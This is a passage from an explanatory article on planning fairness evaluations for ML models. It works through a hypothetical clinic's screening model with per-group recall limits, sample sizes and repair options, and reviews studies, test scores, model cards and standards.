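Teams that build products on these models often test them much less formally. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most used other companies' models to build products for areas such as medical documentation, legal research and education.

Twelve of the 19 participants described starting with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 used automated tests. Some looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but nobody reported running a broad set of benchmarks on the finished product. One participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes.

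Seventeen practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because valid feedback was sometimes not specific. A team building a training chatbot tested it with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this and did not know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, persona or reply length.

A precise score could be just as hard to use. A chatbot that searches company documents depends on the search system, the instructions, the model and its settings, and a low score does not show which one caused it. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if the chatbot scored 0.5 for how well its answers matched the source documents. The best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described teams releasing products with known problems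 because the evaluation came too late for them to be fixed.

van der Maden and colleagues regard informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and want researchers to help teams make them more systematic. That is sensible for judging tone or usefulness. It is much less convincing for fairness, because a developer sees only how the product treats one person at a time. The chatbot team learned about the patronising tone only by recruiting someone unlike themselves, and one complaint could not tell them whether the chatbot talked down to everybody or mainly to young Black women. Paired conversations could.

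The 19 interviewees came largely through professional networks and described their own work, so they may have been more interested in evaluation than most. Teams that had given up on testing probably would not have volunteered.

The researchers recommend planning the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could change to fix it. It then changes one thing at a time and records the effect. This takes patience, because the same prompt can produce different answers. One participant described a model that worked "two times in five". If a new instruction raised that to three times in five, the team would need about 100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and with only five trials of each it could easily keep the worse version.

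## What a sound test plan contains

A team that sees its results before deciding what counts as failure can usually find a reason to release the model. The clinic can avoid this by writing a test plan before it scores model Y. The choices in the plan also affect the result. In two case studies of object recognition, *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) found that the choice of data, metric and sampling method could enlarge, shrink or even reverse the gaps between groups.

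### The ten steps

No single document covers everything, so these steps come from several.

1. State the decision and who it affects. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends writing down a model's intended uses, its intended users and the uses that are out of scope. The clinic would write that Y decides which adults get a letter offering a follow-up test, and that doctors must not use it to rule out the disease in someone with symptoms.
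2. Check the prediction target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* includes problem formulation among the stages where unfairness can enter. Some ill people never see a doctor, so the clinic should give everyone in the test set a definitive test instead of relying on recorded diagnoses.
3. List the errors and their costs. Lones advises developers to talk to experts in the field before building a model. The clinic's doctors count a missed illness as nine false alarms, and they should also write down the range they find plausible.
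4. Choose a main metric and set limits on others, as Ng recommends. The clinic ranks models by net benefit at a 10% threshold. A model must also find at least 85% of the ill people in each group and wrongly flag no more than 20% of the healthy ones.
5. Name the groups and the minimum number of people from each. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* recommends checking that every group has enough data.
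6. Fix the pass rules before anyone sees the results. The same guidance separates confirmatory tests, which a team plans in advance, from exploratory ones, in which it looks for unexpected gaps. The clinic should also decide how many versions the team may submit and who can approve an exception.
7. Run the test. Lones warns developers not to look closely at the test data while exploring their data, because patterns they notice there could influence the model.
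8. Record the results. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, from a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, recommends describing the test set's known flaws and the effects the team expects the model to have. Those expectations give the team something to compare later results with.
9. Release in stages. Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, recommend giving a new model a small share of cases while the old one handles the rest. They also want teams to practise switching back to the old model before an emergency.
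10. Monitor the model and test it again. Partnership on AI suggests deciding in advance what will trigger an update, such as a metric reaching a certain level or a year passing, whichever comes first. The clinic can use the same triggers for a new test, and should name the person responsible.

### How many people the test needs

To measure a recall of 85% in a group with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the clinic needs about 100 ill people from that group. If 5% of the group is ill, that means testing about 2,000 people. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

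The number of ill people also affects how often the test gives the wrong result. The table gives the chance that a group's measured recall is at least 85%.

| True recall | Chance of passing with 10 ill people | Chance of passing with 100 ill people |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 1% |
| 80% | 38% | 13% |
| 85% | 54% | 57% |
| 90% | 74% | 96% |

A test on only 10 ill people too often passes a poor model or fails a good one. Even with 100, a model whose true recall is exactly the required 85% fails more than 40% of the time, so developers should aim for a true recall of about 90%.

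A stricter rule would require the whole 95% interval to be above 85%. With 100 ill people, a model would have to find at least 92 of them, and a model with a true recall of 90% would pass only about a third of the time. This rule suits a model that could do serious harm. It also gives the team a reason to recruit more people from small groups, because a larger sample makes a good model more likely to pass.

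Testing more groups makes a model more likely to fail by chance. If a model has a true recall of 90% in eight groups with 100 ill people each, there is a 28% chance that its measured recall falls below 85% in at least one group. But leaving out combined groups, such as Black women, can hide discrimination. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* gives the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The company's secretaries were all white and its Black factory workers were all men, but the judges reasoned that it could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired both women and Black people.

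### The decision on model Y

Suppose Y wrongly flags the same share of healthy people in both groups. Its results are:

| Group | Ill people found | Recall | 95% interval | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 of 400 | 94% | 92% to 96% | 920 of 7,600 (12%) |
| B | 74 of 100 | 74% | 65% to 83% | 230 of 1,900 (12%) |

Y has a higher net benefit than X and stays within the limit on false alarms, but its recall in group B is too low. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if the true recall were 85%, Y would find 74 or fewer of the 100 positive cases only about 0.3% of the time. The clinic therefore holds Y back.

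Holding Y back harms patients, including some in group B. Y finds 74 of the 100 ill people in that group, while X finds 30, and without screening none would be found. If the clinic screens 10,000 people a year and has no other screening, a three-month delay would miss about 112 ill people, including 18 or 19 from group B. Raising recall in group B to 85% would find 11 more people a year, so it would take about 20 months to make up for the group's missed cases. The clinic should set a deadline for repairing Y.

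Before choosing a repair, the clinic should find out why Y does worse in group B. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends reviewing every choice that could have caused a gap, such as the target, the data and the inputs, and testing alternatives. Finding the cause can be hard, even with training. In the paper's study, 37 students with some training in machine learning heard a 45-minute lecture on how such choices cause harm, then tried to explain harms in real applications. One group of students blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on the tool's use of only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused it.

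Some of the gap may also come from differences between the patients. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities. For example, if ill people in group B tend to be at an earlier stage of the disease, even a good model might miss more of them.

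The clinic then has four options.

**More data.** A larger test set is unlikely to change the conclusion, since even the top of the interval is below 85%. More training data might help if Y's training data included few ill people from group B, but finding another 500 would mean testing about 10,000 people from that group. If group B's records lack blood tests, collecting those would be quicker.

Suppose 150 people in group B score between 6% and 10%, just below the current threshold. If Y is calibrated for group B, about 12 of them are ill. Lowering the group's threshold to 6% would flag all 150, raising recall to 86% and adding 138 false alarms. Y would then meet both limits, but the total cost in group B, counting a miss as nine false alarms, would rise from 464 to 494. With calibrated scores, lowering the threshold below 10% always raises the cost, because the 10% threshold comes from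 the same cost ratio.

The result is different if Y underestimates risk in group B. If 20 of the 150 were ill, flagging them all would raise recall to 94% and lower the cost to 414. The clinic should check calibration in group B first. It would also need legal advice before using a different threshold for each group. Lowering the threshold for everyone would avoid that legal question but send worrying letters to more healthy people in group A, where recall is already 94%.

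It would be better to restrict Y according to whatever makes it fail than to release it only for group A, which would deny group B a useful service. Suppose Y found 56 of the 60 ill people in group B who had recent blood tests, but only 18 of the 40 who did not. The clinic could use Y for patients with recent tests and invite everyone else for a blood test first.

This works only if people attend. If half of the 40 attended and Y did as well for them as for the 60, the clinic would find about 75 of the 100, hardly more than before. Nearly four-fifths of the 40 would have to attend for the clinic to reach 85%.

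Not releasing Y makes sense if the repairs fail and the clinic has something better, such as an existing screening programme. If the alternative is no screening, withholding Y would usually hurt group B, because Y's benefits to that group outweigh its harms by the doctors' own weighting.

If missing blood tests are the cause, the narrower use looks best, because it gives the model the information it lacks. The clinic would still have to confirm the result on new patients, since it found the pattern by studying the old test set. It could run a silent trial with another 2,000 people from group B, perhaps recruited with help from other clinics. Delaying the release would not harm the participants if each got the definitive test.

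### Whether recommended fairness practices work

The clinic can't assume that a repair that worked elsewhere will work on its own data. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight common practices on six data sets, including census, bank-marketing and heart-disease records, to see whether a practice that narrows a gap in one data set still does so in a slightly different one.

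For each data set, the researchers used an algorithm to draw a diagram of which variables influence which. The data often fit several diagrams equally well. In the census records, for example, the algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between gender and occupation. The researchers generated artificial data from the competing diagrams and searched for two similar data sets in which the same practice had conflicting effects on the recall gap. If they found such a pair, they judged the practice not robust.

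Setting a separate threshold for each group was robust in only 5 of 15 combinations of data set and training algorithm. A method that narrows gaps in error rates while trying to preserve calibration was robust in 2 of 15. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs helped in some data sets and did harm in others.

These results probably make the practices look less reliable than they are, because the search was designed to find failures. When Monjezi and colleagues removed inputs on the original data instead, fairness changed much less. Their printed formula for recall also divides by everyone in a group instead of only those who are truly positive. If their software does the same, some of the measured gaps reflect base rates. The study is still a good reason for the clinic to test a new threshold on fresh data.

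In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (2025), Parziale, Voria and colleagues examined simpler engineering practices, such as rescaling the inputs or balancing the numbers of positive and negative examples. They trained models 5,940 times on five data sets, with and without each practice. The most consistent practice was mutation testing, which here meant slightly altering the input data, for example by adding noise.

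The effects of mutation testing still varied. One of the study's measures averages the gaps between groups in recall and in the false positive rate. By this measure, a random forest trained on the COMPAS data had a gap by race of 0.072 with mutation testing and at least 0.15 with each of the other practices reported. For a random forest trained on census data, mutation testing reduced the gap by sex to 0.020, but the gap by race was 0.144, wider than with any other practice reported, and a team that checked only sex would have missed it.

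The researchers also calculated how much performance each practice cost:

cost-effectiveness = (old performance − new performance) / (new gap − old gap)

This ratio is hard to interpret because opposite results can produce the same value. It is 0.5 if accuracy rises by one point and the gap narrows by two, but also if accuracy falls by one point and the gap widens by two. The ratio can also become very large when the gap barely changes, which may explain why one result was −158.8. Parziale and colleagues advise readers to look at the two changes separately, and the clinic should do the same.

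Both studies tested ways to narrow gaps, but neither compared teams that followed a test plan with teams that did not. The argument for the whole plan therefore depends on the reasons for each step.

### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues developed a way to measure whether a team actually carries out its tests. They list 28 tests, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, or a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals:

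score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team with 1 point for monitoring and 6, 5 and 4 points in the other areas therefore scores 1 overall, and can raise that score only by improving its monitoring. Breck and colleagues consider a score above 3 appropriate for mission-critical systems and a score above 5 exceptional.

One of the model tests checks whether offline metrics correlate with live ones. A team deliberately makes a model slightly worse and gives it to a small share of users. If the live results barely change, the offline metric is a poor predictor of them. A clinic shouldn't give patients a deliberately worse model, but it could compare several earlier versions in a silent trial to see whether those with better offline scores find more ill people.

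The team also tests for inclusion by checking whether any inputs correlate strongly with protected attributes and whether predictions differ between groups. A separate test requires adequate quality on every important slice of the data, such as each country. Breck and colleagues suggest an absolute limit on a slice's error and a limit on how much it may worsen from one release to the next. Both limits are necessary. Ten releases that each lower a group's recall by 0.9 points would all pass a one-point limit but together lower it by nine points.

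The scoring has a serious weakness in how it treats fairness. A team could skip the inclusion test, automate the other 27 and get a score of 6, which counts as exceptional. The clinic should therefore require results by group before release, whatever the team's score.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team thought its speech system could not be biased because it processed only sound waves, or "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team realised it had not considered this. Another team discovered during its interview that it could not tell if its worldwide service was failing in a single country.

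One of the least common tests checks that the model receives the same inputs in use as in training. At the clinic, the training data might record blood sugar in one unit and the live system in another. Breck and colleagues found that such errors had caused problems for many teams. But they did not measure whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures, so the score is better evidence of effort than of safety.

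They also recommend monitoring predictions by group, which requires care when groups are small. If the clinic screens 2,000 people from group B a year, it sees only about eight ill people from that group each month, so the margin of error on monthly recall would be about 25 points. The share of group B that Y flags is normally about 15%, with a monthly margin of error of only about 5 points. The clinic can check that share and the quality of the incoming data every month, and measure recall once a year by giving definitive tests to a random sample of the people Y did not flag.

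### Model cards, checklists and standards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposes nine headings:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as groups of people or types of camera
- metrics, including thresholds
- evaluation data
- training data
- results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Much of the clinic's plan fits under these headings, so the clinic can fill in most of the card before the test. But the card has no place for a pass rule. A doctor could read an accurate recall figure of 74% for group B on Y's card and still not know whether the clinic considers that acceptable. The clinic should add its limits and the reasons for them.

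Checklists can remind people of questions they would otherwise miss, as the interviews at Google did. The fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues covers a product from the first idea to the period after launch. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (Mojica-Hanke, Bayona and colleagues, 2023) contains a much longer list of 127 practices, collected from 242 posts on question-and-answer websites and checked by four experts. The list is useful as a reference, but few teams would go through all of it before each release.

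Formal standards cover some of the same ground. IEEE, an engineering association, published its standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025. It covers identifying the people a system affects, examining the data and documenting decisions about bias. The international bodies ISO and IEC have published three relevant documents:

| Document | Year | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
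| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | 2021 | Bias in AI systems | Technical report, for information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | 2022 | Measuring the performance of classifiers | Technical specification, a step short of a full standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | 2024 | Treating unwanted bias in classification and regression | Technical specification |

These documents describe methods and leave each organisation to decide how large a gap it will accept. The clinic could follow all of them and still have to choose its own minimum recall.

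The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing overdue standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on bias. These will carry more weight because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

### Is the plan too slow?

Developers can follow the ten steps and still try dozens of versions of a model, because most of the steps happen once per project and a computer can check each new version against the limits using validation data. Only versions that the team wants to release need the full test. The plan can also be much shorter for a model that does little harm when it fails, such as one that recommends films.

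Fairness tests that start after release can finish too late to apply to the model in use. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the civil-rights organisation NAACP and a law firm to have its lending model investigated for racial discrimination. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recounts that the investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants, then tried many combinations of inputs to find a less discriminatory model. They found one that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had already updated its model. Investigating likely causes of the gap first might have been faster than trying many combinations, and a search before release would have examined the model that customers were about to get.

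### Do fixed limits invite gaming?

A more serious objection is that people who know the limit will work to meet it without improving the model, for example by submitting models until one passes by chance. A model with a true recall of 80% in group B has a 13% chance of passing a test with 100 ill people. If a team submitted ten such models, each tested on new patients, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%. Someone outside the team should hold the test data and count the attempts.

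A team could also raise Y's recall in group B from 74% to 85% by flagging people at random, but it would have to flag about 700 more healthy people. Y would then wrongly flag almost half of the healthy people in group B, which the clinic's limit on false alarms rules out. A minimum recall for each group is also harder to game than a maximum gap between groups, which a team could meet by making the model worse for group A.

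Partnership on AI warns that publishing the details of an evaluation can help outsiders manipulate a system. This is a risk for a fraud model, so its developers might share the details only with an auditor. Patients have little to gain from fooling a screening programme, so the clinic can publish its results in full.

The clinic may also find that 85% was a poor choice, perhaps because no available model can reach it in any group. It should then be able to change the limit, provided it publishes its reason and someone outside the team approves. If it lowered the limit to 70% just after Y scored 74%, without such a reason, patients in group B would have little cause to trust the next limit.
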